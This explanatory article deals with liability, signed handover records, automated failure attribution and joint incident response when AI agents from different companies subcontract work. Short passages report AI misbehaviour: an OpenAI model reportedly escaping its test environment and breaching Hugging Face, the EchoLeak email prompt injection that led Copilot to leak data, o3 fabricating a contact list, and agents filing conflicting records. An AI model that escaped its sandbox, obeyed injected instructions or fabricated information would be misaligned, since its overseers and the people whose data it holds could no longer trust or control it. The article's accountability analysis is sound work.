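In a long chain, the person who set the task can hardly audit the fourth or fifth company down. Tomašev and colleagues propose *liability firebreaks*, points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or halt and ask the person in charge for new authority. An agent that accepts liability in effect insures the user against its subcontractors. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as a financial trade.

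A firebreak is useful even if B already answers for C, because B's contract with A can limit B's ordinary liability. In the second row of the table, A bears half of a loss that C caused, because B's cap is 50,000 euros. At a firebreak, B would have to give up the cap for C's work or stop. If it stopped, an employee at A might see a message explaining that an outside company would read the accounts and that B would not cover that company's mistakes. The employee could then refuse, pay less in advance, or choose another credit checker.

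The proposal doesn't specify what the employee's approval means. B could argue that A, by agreeing to C, also took on the risk of C's mistakes. A could reply that it merely allowed B to use a helper. The contract has to settle this beforehand. Too many requests would also lead the employee to approve everything by habit, so it makes sense to agree on a list of subcontractors that need no further approval.

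The agents can't easily settle the matter between themselves. Tomašev and colleagues note that A2A has no built-in way to negotiate scope, cost and liability before a task starts, and no standard place for a chain of signatures. They consider it too unreliable for the agents to discuss liability in ordinary text instead.

### A new signed agreement at each handover

Recourse also depends on showing what each company asked the next one to do. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) proposes a protocol in which both sides sign an *Obligation Object* before work starts. This machine-readable contract sets out the task, forbidden actions, acceptance tests, required evidence, fee and any collateral. If B's agent passes part of the task to C's, those two sides sign a new one. Each obligation has a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, so later changes are detectable. The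 chain of hashes shows who ordered what from whom.

The paper gives the example of a freight shipment. A logistics agent is allowed to book space up to a certain price. It asks a broker's agent to find some, and the broker's agent asks a carrier's agent to make the booking. The carrier's agent reserves a port slot at a price above the limit, and nobody can reverse the booking. If each handover had a signed obligation, an investigator could compare the terms. If the limit appears in the broker's obligation but not in the carrier's, the broker's side failed to pass it on. If it appears in both, the carrier's side ignored it.

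After the work is done, several checkers compare the evidence with what the agent was obliged to do, and RAILS turns their findings into payment instructions. In a worked example, a coding agent is hired for 1,500 dollars to repair a payments program. It repairs the fault but adds outside software without permission. The customer releases 1,300 dollars and keeps 200 to cover removing the software, while 500 dollars of the agent's collateral stays frozen during a 24-hour appeal period.

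de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan work for Evolutionairy AI, the company behind RAILS, and tested it on invented cases. They gave nine language models 180 reports of finished software work to judge. When a report rested only on the working agent's own word, the models accepted between 0% and 96.7% of the defective work. The four that accepted none also rejected at least half of the sound work. RAILS accepted no defective work in these cases, because its rules there did not let a payment rest on an agent's own word. This supports a requirement for outside evidence, but says little about subcontracting. The paper itself leaves open how to assign fault along a chain when the final output is bad.

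### If C is insolvent, anonymous or abroad

An *insolvent* C is mainly B's problem, because B still owes A whatever their contract provides but gets little or nothing back from C. B therefore has good reason to check C's finances beforehand, which a credit company should be able to do. A firebreak would protect A further by removing B's cap, but only if B had the money or insurance to pay.

Collateral would help B if it were large enough. In the coding example it was a third of the fee, and a sample bid in the paper by Tomašev and colleagues includes a bond of 50 cents on a five-dollar job. Both amounts are small because they are based on the price of the work, whereas A's loss depends on what A does with the answer. A bond of a few euros would cover very little of a loss of 100,000. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge that they have not proved the required collateral would be adequate.

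If C is anonymous, B has nobody to sue. RAILS assumes a working identity system already exists. A signature may show only that the same unknown party signed twice. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that existing protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. The paper proposes a register that ties every agent to an identified person or organisation. Until such a register exists, a bond is the only thing B could seize from an unknown subcontractor. The firebreak works well here, because a sensible B would refuse to insure a stranger, and its agent would have to stop.

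If C is abroad, B knows whom to sue but may find suing too expensive. If C's liability is capped at 10,000 euros, a lawsuit in another country could easily cost B more than it recovers. B and C can reduce the problem by choosing arbitration, because more than 170 countries have joined a convention under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. The signed obligations would be useful evidence, though de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan accept that the legal weight of such obligations varies from country to country. A benefits from dealing only with B, provided B is closer to home.

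A's protection therefore depends mostly on B's contract and B's ability to pay. Signed records make a claim easier to prove, but they don't ensure that B can pay it.

### Seven clauses for the building firm and the credit company

A contract between the two companies could contain the following terms, in plain words. The sums and periods are illustrative.

1. The credit company promises that its agent will do what the attached copy of its Agent Card declares and will meet the attached quality measures. It will announce changes and report faults within the times set there.
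2. The building firm will state in each request what it needs the rating for and how much money depends on it. The building firm alone decides whether to rely on the rating.
3. If the credit company breaks a promise in this contract, it will pay for the loss that results, up to 60,000 euros per rating. It will pay less if the building firm's own carelessness contributed to the loss. The limit does not apply to deliberate wrongdoing.
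4. If an outsider makes a claim against either company, that company will tell the other within five working days. The two will share whatever they have to pay according to how far each caused the harm.
5. The credit company may use the subcontractors on the attached list and answers for their work as if it were its own. Before using any other, its agent must stop and ask a named employee of the building firm. That employee's approval does not reduce the credit company's liability.
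6. With each rating, the credit company will name every subcontractor involved and sign a statement of what each one did and how the credit company checked it. A false statement is a breach of this contract.
7. Both companies will keep their records of each request and result for six years, and may show them to their owners, auditors, regulators and courts. Both will carry enough insurance to meet clause 3, and will take any dispute they cannot settle to arbitration in an agreed city.

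The limit in clause 3 is just above the 50,000 euros at which, in the model, care becomes worth its cost to the credit company. It is well below the 100,000-euro advance, so the building firm still has a reason to read the accounts or pay in stages. Clause 2 also helps the credit company, because the company can decline a request or charge more when the sum at stake is unusually large.

The credit company will want a higher price for these terms, and it may refuse to negotiate with a builder who has twelve employees. That builder can still check the cap in the standard terms and set the purchasing agent's payment limit to match. If the credit company will pay at most 100 euros for a wrong rating, the builder should risk no more on that rating than 100 euros plus what the business can afford to lose.

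## What records show whose failure it was?

To recover even 100 euros from the credit company, that builder would have to show that the credit company's service failed. Suppose the builder's log records that the credit checker returned "low risk", while the credit company's log records that it returned "low risk, confidence 55%". Both companies may have kept their logs honestly. If the credit company's software dropped the confidence figure while sending the answer, the credit company failed to disclose the limits of its rating. If the purchasing agent discarded the figure on arrival, the builder ignored a warning. Each log covers only its own company's systems, so neither shows which of these happened.

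An August 2026 opinion article on the American news site Observer imagines the same problem in medicine, with a chain of agents from different companies delivering the wrong drug. At best, each company has a log that "proves its own innocence", but nobody has recorded what passed between the companies. The logs may also contradict each other, since Shekkizhar and colleagues found agents filing records that conflicted with the other side's.

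Complete logs on both sides may still not show who was at fault. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) describes a buyer who has a supplier's offer checked and then accepts a revised offer. The logs record the check and the acceptance, but not whether the check covered the terms the buyer accepted.

### What a shared record should contain

Both companies need the same record of the handover, and each has to add what only it knows. Some fields are mostly useful for checking whether one of the companies met its duty.

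| Field | What it shows about the building firm | What it shows about the credit company |
|---|---|---|
| Shared task identifier | Which payment relied on this rating | Which data and software produced this rating |
| Who authorised the task | Whether a manager or a written policy allowed the agent to ask and to pay | Whether it served a customer entitled to ask |
| Exact request | Whether the firm named the right supplier and explained its purpose | Whether the agent answered the question it received |
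| Permissions | Whether the firm gave away more access than the task needed | Whether the agent kept within that access |
| Agent and model version | Little, unless the firm had approved only certain versions | Whether a change came just before the error |
| Result and stated confidence | What the firm knew when it paid | Whether the answer met the declared standard and disclosed its limits |
| Checks before relying | Whether anyone looked at the accounts | Little |
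| Times | Whether the checks came before the payment | How old the data was, and whether staff already knew of a fault |

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) explains why the authorisation and version fields need supporting evidence. An owner may deny responsibility for what an agent did, or may build up an agent's reputation and then secretly replace its model. The paper proposes an identity system that ties each agent to a fingerprint of its model, to its measured behaviour and to the person who delegated authority to it. A credit company that rents its model may be unable to fingerprint it, but can at least record the dated version name.

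The A2A protocol supplies only some of these fields. A task has a number, a status, a history and the resulting artifacts, but AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, a 2026 article from an open project on agent infrastructure, points out that nothing in it identifies the requested work. The caller can't specify which skill on the Agent Card it is using, so the remote agent has to infer this from the message text. The protocol also has no standard field for the purpose of the request or the amount of money at stake.

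AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the skill, the action and the resources involved. The declaration could only narrow the caller's existing permissions, because otherwise a dishonest caller could grant itself new ones. Nobody has registered such an extension yet, and it would still need a field for the purpose of the request. The protocol also doesn't tie an approval to a task number, so if an employee approves something at 14:22, the record has to add which task and action the approval covered.

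### How both sides sign a handover

The shared identifier has to exist before the first message goes out. An A2A task number comes too late for that, so the building firm's software should create its own identifier and put it in the message's field for extra data. The exchange could then work like this:

1. The building firm's system signs the identifier, the exact request, the permissions and the time, and sends them to the credit company.
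2. The credit company's system checks the signature and returns a signed receipt, which contains the identifier and a hash of the request.
3. When the rating is ready, the credit company signs a statement with the identifier, the same hash, the rating, the stated confidence, the date of the accounts and the software versions.
4. The building firm's system checks this statement and signs a receipt for it. Only then can the purchasing agent pay.

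Each company keeps copies of all four records. The building firm can't later claim that it sent a different registration number, because it signed the request containing the number. The credit company can't deny receiving the request or change the rating afterwards. The companies can settle the dispute over "confidence 55%" by checking whether the figure is in the statement for which the firm signed a receipt.

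A signature from only one side would not be enough. *Notarized Agents* (2026) compares designs for signed receipts by who holds the signing key. In several of them the operator's own platform signs, so the operator vouches for itself. The paper's own design has the receiving service sign instead. At least one existing format has added signatures from both sides. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) gives a security reason for requiring both. If only the receiving side signs, a thief who steals the credit company's key can forge a record in which the building firm ordered a rating it never asked for. The forgery fails if the record also needs the firm's signature.

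A company could still say somebody else used its key. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents, keeps the key in a protected part of the system that the agent can't read. The company can then deny a signed action only by claiming someone broke into the signing system. An investigator can test that claim by examining how the company protected the key.

In the fourth step, the building firm could take the rating and never send the receipt, leaving the credit company with no proof of delivery. Adding a receipt for the receipt would only move the problem, because whoever sends the last message has no proof that it arrived. The companies could deliver results through a third party that records when each result is collected, or the credit company could stop serving customers who don't sign receipts.

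### What signatures leave open

A signed rating can be wrong. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) describes a design in which a receipt can tie a "low risk" rating to a particular passage in a particular version of the supplier's accounts, and software can check that nobody has altered the link. Separate evaluators, such as a language model or a person, judge whether the passage supports the rating.

Signatures also don't prove that a company's internal account is honest. *CATP* (2026) proposes signed receipts that show which rule allowed an agent's action, but acknowledges that a receipt can't independently prove that the computer that produced it is trustworthy, or the order in which it did things. The building firm could pay first, invent a check afterwards and sign both. This would be harder if its system had to send a hash of the check to an outside timestamping service before releasing the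 money. *CATP* has a related rule that the system must save the record of an action's approval before the action can go ahead.

A valid signature does not show that the signer had authority to commit the company. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) requires separate evidence for who wrote a message, whether it entered a log, whether the other side received it and whether the sender had authority. A record could pass the first three tests and fail the fourth if, for example, a purchasing agent correctly signed a request that its company's policy forbade.

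### Can software find the agent that failed?

A complete record may run to hundreds of messages, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the mistake. Most of this work starts from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, human annotators marked the agent responsible, the reason, and the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method in the original tests identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

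Results have improved a lot since then:

| Method | Test logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on critiques from several evaluators | Shorter Who&When logs | 69% | 38% |
| ASCon, a specialised model, with help from a large language model | Both kinds of Who&When log | 67% | 43% |
| ASCon alone | Logs similar to its training data | 81% | 63% |
| Best of five commercial models | Shorter Who&When logs, 9 steps on average | 67% | 52% |
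| Best of five commercial models | Longer Who&When logs, 29 steps on average | 82% | 39% |

The first row comes from *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the next two from *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026), and the last two from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In each of the last two rows, the best agent score and the best step score came from different models. The percentages for the longer logs are consistent with a test of only 28 runs, in which one case changes the score by 3.6 points.

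Without a large model's help, ASCon identified the right step in 63% of logs like those it had trained on, but in only 20% of the less familiar Who&When logs. A dispute between two companies would almost certainly involve unfamiliar agents too.

Xia and colleagues note that annotators often disagree, so the human labels are uncertain too. *Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids this by creating failures with known causes. Its pipeline exactly replays the start of a successful run, inserts one error and lets the run continue. This has produced 12,326 failed runs.

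### What would such a finding be worth in a dispute?

English civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely to be true than not. A tool's record of naming the right agent in 67% of cases doesn't settle that question, because the figure is an average over other people's failures and a court has to combine it with the rest of the evidence. Suppose the signed records suggest an 80% chance that the credit company was at fault and a 20% chance that the building firm was. A tool that is right two times in three then identifies the building firm. If exactly one of them was at fault and the tool is equally accurate for both, the chance that it was the building firm rises only to 33%.

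The tool probably isn't equally accurate for the building firm and the credit company. Xia and colleagues found that such methods often wrongly attribute failures to agents that check or retrieve information late in a run, because earlier mistakes first become visible there. In the supplier example, the mistake becomes visible when the building firm's purchasing agent pays, so a tool with this bias would tend to attribute the credit company's errors to the building firm.

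The benchmark also assumes a single decisive mistake and a full log. It has no label for the case in which the credit company used old accounts and the building firm ignored their date. Jiang and colleagues also tested their method on a benchmark that allows several faulty agents, where it scored only 32% at matching each faulty agent to its type of error (measured by F1, which penalises both missed errors and false accusations). Most importantly, the tool is designed to find a cause, whereas a court may need to find a breach of duty. The credit checker may have taken the decisive step while doing everything its operator had promised.

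At this level of accuracy, a tool can help an investigator decide where to look first, but it is poor evidence on its own, especially if one company chose the tool and supplied the log.

### Running the task again

An investigator can get better evidence by changing one thing and running the task again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a finished transcript can't show whether something caused the failure or merely happened alongside it. They propose restoring the agent to a saved point in the run, changing only the suspect part of its history, and letting it continue.

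The building firm's saved point would be just after the rating arrived. The investigator could replace "low risk" with "cannot rate" and see whether the purchasing agent still paid. If it did, the rating wasn't what caused the payment. The credit company could rerun its agent with newer accounts to see whether the old ones had made a difference.

The saved state has to be accurate, which can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states, using a fixed program instead of a language model and tools that failed at random. Copies restored from identical saved states always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Once the researchers saved that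 too, every copy matched the original run.

Two experts who restored the same faulty snapshot could agree with each other and both be wrong, so an investigator should first rerun the task unchanged and compare the result with the original. Exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on its developer's servers, so the investigator would have to run each version of the task many times. If the purchasing agent paid in 19 of 20 runs after a "low risk" rating and in 2 of 20 after "cannot rate", that would be strong evidence that the rating affected the decision to pay. These runs would be possible only if the original model version were still available.

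### Sharing a record without sharing secrets

The two companies could write to one common record. Eberhardt and Habiba studied this with Talea, an experimental system that combines A2A with the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. They set six requirements: verifiable identities, a record that shows who wrote what, published formats, replies tied to exact content, a way for new participants to join, and control over who sees what. The AT Protocol supports the first five but doesn't control access to individual records. It also can't recall a record once others have copied it.

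In their worked example, an airline needs 300 hotel rooms after a disrupted flight and negotiates with three competing hotels. No hotel may see the others' prices or learn how many rooms the airline still needs, because a hotel that knew either could charge more. Each hotel shares a separate record with the airline, and only the airline can link the three. A hotel therefore gets no more from this "shared record" than from an ordinary signed log of its own messages. A building firm that compared three credit checkers would be in the airline's position.

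A company can still learn some of what is in other companies' records when those records are hidden from it. When the airline asks the first hotel to accept 560 dirhams a room, it bases that figure on a rival's confidential offer of 580, so the first hotel can infer something about the rival's offer from the request.

The study did not measure any benefit. Its sandbox has a single operator, and the commercial controls exist only as a design. It also didn't examine companies that cooperate on one deal and agree to share a record of it, which is closer to the situation of the building firm and the credit company. For now, signed messages with a copy on each side look simpler and sufficient for two companies.

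The credit company's main objection to fuller records is that its log may reveal trade secrets about how it scores suppliers. It can keep the log private and give the building firm only a hash of it, which an investigator can later check against the log. The company should add a long random number before computing the hash. Otherwise a customer could work out a short entry, such as one of three possible ratings, by hashing each possibility and seeing which one matches.

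If the supplier is the joiner who trades under her own name, her details are *personal data*, and a permanent shared log would keep copies of them in two places and make them hard to correct or delete. The GDPR lets companies keep data they need for legal claims, but not indefinitely. The companies can store her details separately with a random number, put only a hash of the two in the shared record, and delete both when the retention period ends.

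Storage costs depend on what the companies keep. Eberhardt and Habiba list these costs as something to measure but give no figures. As a rough estimate, if each of the credit company's 10,000 monthly ratings produced 20 kilobytes of signed records, six years of them would take up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Keeping five megabytes of source documents for each rating would take 3.6 terabytes, which is still affordable. Saved states for rerunning tasks could take up much more space, so it makes sense to keep them only for large payments.

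The article in Observer argues that incentives are a bigger obstacle than engineering, because a record that traces the handover also shows who is to blame. It predicts that large customers will demand such records before regulators do, as insurers and buyers did with aircraft maintenance. A bank could plausibly make that demand, but the builder with twelve employees will probably get whatever records the credit company already keeps.

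### Is an agent's written reasoning good evidence?

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and this text is more useful to an investigator than an explanation requested afterwards. If the credit checker wrote "accounts are 26 months old" before returning "low risk", the log proves that it had the date of the accounts. That is good evidence that the service could have warned its customer.

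The same text is much weaker evidence of *why* the agent gave its answer. Observer's article warns that a model asked to explain itself produces a plausible story after the fact, and research has shown that such stories can misrepresent what drove the answer. Zheng and colleagues found a related gap when they asked a small model, Qwen 7B, to find the failing step in the shorter logs. Its written answers were right at most 14% of the time, while a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations found the step 48% of the time. The experiment concerned finding other agents' mistakes, but it shows that a model's written answer can leave out information contained in its activations.

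The absence of a fact from an agent's written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignored it. The purchasing agent may have taken the 55% confidence figure into account without mentioning it. Records of the data each agent retrieved and the actions it took are more reliable, and an investigator can test a claimed reason by rerunning the task without it. The reasoning may also contain trade secrets or personal data, which is another reason not to copy it routinely to the other company.

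### Showing the records to a neutral examiner

The companies can avoid showing each other everything by agreeing in advance on an independent examiner. Both would give the examiner their full logs in confidence, and the examiner would report only what is needed to resolve the dispute. The examiner might report that the rating relied on accounts 26 months old and that nobody checked the date, without revealing how the credit company weighs debt against profit or who the building firm's other suppliers are.

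Signed records make this practical. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* describes a way to package the evidence for each message so that someone can verify it later without access to the original systems. The examiner could confirm the signatures, compare each private log with its earlier hash, and look for gaps in the numbering. To investigate what caused the payment, the examiner could also supervise a rerun on each company's own computers, so that neither had to hand over its software.

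For losses too small to justify an examiner, software could compare the signed fields and trigger an agreed fixed payment. An examiner can't recover information that nobody recorded, so the contract should state which company must keep each field and allow the examiner to count a missing field against that company. If the credit company can't produce the date of the accounts it used, for example, the examiner would treat those accounts as out of date.

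## How can the two parties respond to an incident together?

An examiner usually starts work weeks after the loss. In the first hours neither company knows who was at fault, but both can prevent further losses. The building firm may have other pending payments that rely on the same service, and the credit company may be sending the same kind of wrong rating to other customers.

### Does a wrong rating count as an incident?

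Most companies base their incident plans on cybersecurity guidance, which may not cover a wrong credit rating. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an incident as something that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without lawful authority, or that violates law or security policy. If the credit checker used old accounts because an update from the company register failed to load, the credit company's security team could reasonably say that the problem belongs to someone else, because nobody broke in.

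The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), defines AI incidents more broadly, counting declining accuracy and harmful outputs as well as attacks. That definition suits the two companies better. They could agree to treat any suspected wrong rating as an incident if somebody relied on it for more than a certain sum.

The previous NIST guide described incident response as a cycle of four phases, which a separate team usually completed in a day or two. Incidents are now more frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues spread the work over six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. They also advise organisations to share lessons as soon as they are found, and to use whichever life cycle suits the organisation.

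When an incident involves two companies, each needs its own incident commander. CoSAI's sample table of roles has one commander, who is accountable for taking a model offline, and an engineer who does it. But the building firm's commander has no authority to take the credit company's model offline.

### Who does what at each stage

| Stage | Only the building firm can | Only the credit company can | Both need to |
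|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Decide which payments to stop if ratings become doubtful | Build a way to suspend the service or restore an earlier version | Agree contacts, notice times and who may stop what |
| Detection | See that a supplier has failed to deliver to it | See a rise in errors across customers | Take each other's reports seriously |
| Notice | Say how much money depends on the rating | Find and warn other affected customers | Identify the task and stop deleting records |
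| Containment | Stop relying on ratings, freeze payments and withdraw permissions | Suspend the service or roll it back | Tell each other about every stop |
| Investigation | Explain why it relied on the rating | Explain how the rating came about | Match their records and rerun the task |
| Correction | Revisit decisions it has already made | Repair the fault and reissue ratings | Check that corrections reach every copy |
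| Reporting | Tell its owners and the people its decisions affected | Tell its own regulators and customers | Check that their accounts of the facts agree |
| Review | Change its payment limits and checks | Change its tests and monitoring | Agree on changes, with a named person and a date for each |

*Preparation* should include a list of the outside agents the purchasing agent uses and the decisions that depend on each. Without this list, the firm won't know what to stop. CoSAI also recommends rehearsals. Late on a Friday, the credit company could send a practice message that yesterday's ratings were wrong, and see whether anybody at the building firm answers and can find yesterday's payments.

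The companies should also test their investigation tools. Hugging Face used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, to investigate the OpenAI break-in described below. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation* (2026) explains that safety guardrails on commercial models usually block the questions investigators need to ask.

Each company has only part of the evidence needed for *detection*. The building firm knows that one supplier has failed, but this sometimes happens even with a good rating service. The credit company has thousands of ratings but may not hear about failed deliveries. It therefore needs an easy way for customers to report doubts and a quick way to deal with false alarms. Its software could repeat each disputed rating with the latest accounts and alert an engineer if the rating changes.

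Both companies should stop deleting records at the first notice of an incident, and the credit company should ask its model supplier to do the same. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, noted that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some Anthropic and OpenAI customers had agreements under which the developer stored nothing. If a building supplier fails two months after its rating, the model supplier's record of that rating may already be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents help with financial decisions.

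Containment can destroy evidence, because restoring an earlier version may erase the state that produced the error. The credit company should save a copy of that state first if doing so takes minutes rather than hours. At the building firm, stopping the purchasing agent may not stop other agents it has started. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown signal pass down to them automatically, with a time limit on any agent that misses it. The signal doesn't cover a task that another company has already accepted, so the firm has to ask that company to cancel it.

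### Finding the cause and correcting the copies

For the *investigation*, Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. *System factors* come from how developers built the agent, such as software that never loaded the new register file. *Contextual factors* come from the particular task, such as a request that did not mention payment in advance. *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in handling information, such as retrieving the date of the accounts and then ignoring it. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

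This sorting is useful because different people can correct different causes. The credit company can repair its software, and the building firm can write a better request. The companies should go through the three groups once for each agent, because the purchasing agent had its own system factor, which was that someone had allowed it to pay 100,000 euros after a single answer. A court could still find that the company behind the smallest technical cause was the most careless, because the groups do not measure blame.

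Investigators can rarely find the cause of an incident from a short public statement. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email obtain private data. Public notices described what happened, but outsiders could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the email's hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised that they weren't and obeyed anyway. These two causes might need different fixes. To tell which occurred, investigators would need the detailed logs, the model's written reasoning, and a history of changes to Copilot's defences.

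*Correction* takes longer than repairing the service because agents may have copied the wrong answer. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment called AI Village, in which OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

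A purchasing agent with "low risk" in its memory could similarly keep using the old rating after a new one arrives. The firm needs to find and mark every stored copy, and to review the suppliers it turned down. If the same fault gave the joiner a "high risk" rating, she lost an order and may not know why, and only the firm can offer her another chance.

For the *review*, CoSAI recommends a blameless post-mortem, which looks for weaknesses in the system instead of someone to punish. That makes staff more willing to describe their mistakes. The building firm's owners can still hold its managers accountable in a separate meeting. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting incident reports does not by itself reduce risk, because somebody has to analyse causes and compare cases. The credit company is better placed to compare cases because it has reports from many customers.

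### From first suspicion to closing review

The two companies can agree that each may stop anything it runs, immediately and without permission, but must tell the other within an hour. Neither may operate the other's systems. After a stop, the credit company decides when its service is fit to run again, and the building firm decides when to start relying on it again.

The timeline below applies this rule to the supplier example. The agreed times are illustrative, and the days are working days.

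| Time | Who acts | What happens | Agreed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:00 | Building firm's site manager | Reports that the materials have not arrived and the supplier does not answer | As soon as possible |
| 09:30 | Building firm's finance director | Freezes payments based on the credit company's ratings, including a 40,000-euro advance due at noon | As soon as possible |
| 10:15 | Finance director | Sends the credit company the task identifier, the rating and the sum at stake | One hour after the freeze |
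| 10:45 | Credit company's duty engineer | Acknowledges the notice, stops the deletion of logs and saves a copy of the system | One hour after the notice |
| 13:00 | Duty engineer | Confirms that a register update never loaded, so the rating used accounts 26 months old, and tells the finance director | Four hours after the notice |
| 13:15 | Credit company's service director | Makes the agent answer "cannot rate" for companies in the missing update, and tells customers about the restriction | Notice within one hour |
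| Day 3 | Credit company's customer manager | Warns the customers who received the 500 affected ratings | Two working days after confirmation |
| Day 6 | Service director | Reissues the ratings after repairing and testing the service | Five working days after confirmation |
| Day 8 | Finance director | Finishes checking earlier decisions and allows small orders to use the ratings again | The firm decides |
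| Day 10 | Both directors | Exchange written accounts of the facts and list any disagreements | Ten working days after the notice |
| Day 30 | Both directors | Close the review with dated changes, and send unresolved facts to the examiner | Thirty working days after the notice |

The finance director acted on weak evidence at 09:30, with one missing delivery and no known cause. That was sensible because delaying a 40,000-euro payment for a day does little harm. The service director needed better evidence, since the company issues about 330 ratings a day and stopping them all would affect everyone. If the duty engineer had not found the extent of the fault within four hours, the company should have suspended the service or attached a warning to every rating.

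People may hesitate to stop a service if they fear a claim for the interruption. The contract could therefore excuse a stop of up to 24 hours if the company had a reasonable suspicion and gave notice on time. The parties can wait until the facts are clear to settle who finally bears the 100,000 euros.

If the credit company had passed part of the work to the data company, their contract would need shorter notice times, because the credit company can't give the building firm its first findings within four hours if the data company has two days to reply. A builder with twelve employees can give all its roles on this list to one person, provided that a second person can also stop payments when the first is on holiday.

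### Whom does the law require them to tell?

Contractual notice times do not replace reporting duties. The main EU deadlines fall on different parties:

| Rule | Who must tell whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | A controller tells the data protection authority | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware |
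| GDPR, Article 33 | A processor tells its controller | A personal data breach | Without undue delay |
| GDPR, Article 34 | A controller tells the people affected | A breach likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system tells the market surveillance authority | A serious incident | Immediately after finding a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of becoming aware; 10 days for a death; two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
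| AI Act, Article 26 | A deployer tells the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority | A serious incident | Immediately |
| DORA, Article 19, and its technical standards | A financial firm tells its supervisor | A major technology incident | First notice within four hours of classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware; an update within 72 hours of the first notice; a final report within a month of the latest update |

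The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and to require notice only of high-risk breaches, so companies should check which version applies when they write their plan.

The stale accounts in the timeline would probably trigger none of these duties. The building firm is not a financial firm, and a wrong rating of a limited company does not involve personal data. Even an outdated rating of the joiner is not necessarily a *personal data breach*, defined as a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of data. The credit company would still have to correct her data.

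The answer would change if a competitor had read the firm's requests about the joiner. The two companies are separate controllers, so each would have to assess its own duty to report, and neither could assume that the other's report covered both. If the credit company were only a processor, then under EU guidance the firm's 72 hours to report would normally start when the credit company told it about the breach. A delay by the credit company therefore wouldn't shorten the firm's time to report, but the joiner would wait longer to learn that someone has her data.

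Article 73 will matter little for credit scoring until December 2027, when the rules for such high-risk systems take effect. A *serious incident* means serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A discriminatory rating of the joiner might qualify. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later efforts to find the cause.

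A bank that used the credit company would need much faster notice than the building firm, because it might have to report to its supervisor within 24 hours. The building firm's contract gives the credit company two working days to warn other customers. DORA says the bank's contract must require the supplier to help during an incident, free or at a price set beforehand. The credit company could notify all its customers by the bank's shorter deadline, since the same investigation produces the facts for each of them.

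### One organisation, agreed rules or the open internet

How much of this plan is possible depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation runs every agent. If the building firm had its own credit checker, one manager could stop the payment, suspend the checker and read both logs. Reid and colleagues want human reviewers in these organisations to have authority to pause work, withdraw access, reverse prepared actions and switch to manual operation. The cause can still be hard to find, because harm sometimes comes from several actions that were each reasonable on their own.

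In *federated governance*, several organisations agree on common rules, as the building firm and the credit company have done in their contract. Each can stop only its own agents. Reid and colleagues recommend compulsory incident reporting between the participants and a response plan for data leaks, agreed in advance. They also want the agreement to specify whose reading of a disputed term counts. Otherwise each company can insist that its agent acted correctly, and the recovery stalls. A shared platform can add a waiting period before transactions become final, or a *circuit breaker* that automatically slows or pauses activity when the activity passes a limit.

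Once money or data has passed from one company to the other, neither can reverse the transfer on its own. Recovery then depends on cooperation, a dispute procedure or a court, all of which are much slower than the agents.

In *open environments*, the agents' owners have no common rules and may not know each other. If the purchasing agent had found an anonymous credit checker in a public registry, the finance director would have nobody to call at 10:15. She also would not be able to tell an honest error from an attack, so sending a detailed account of the firm's losses might help an attacker. When an owner withdraws a credential, there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might still accept it.

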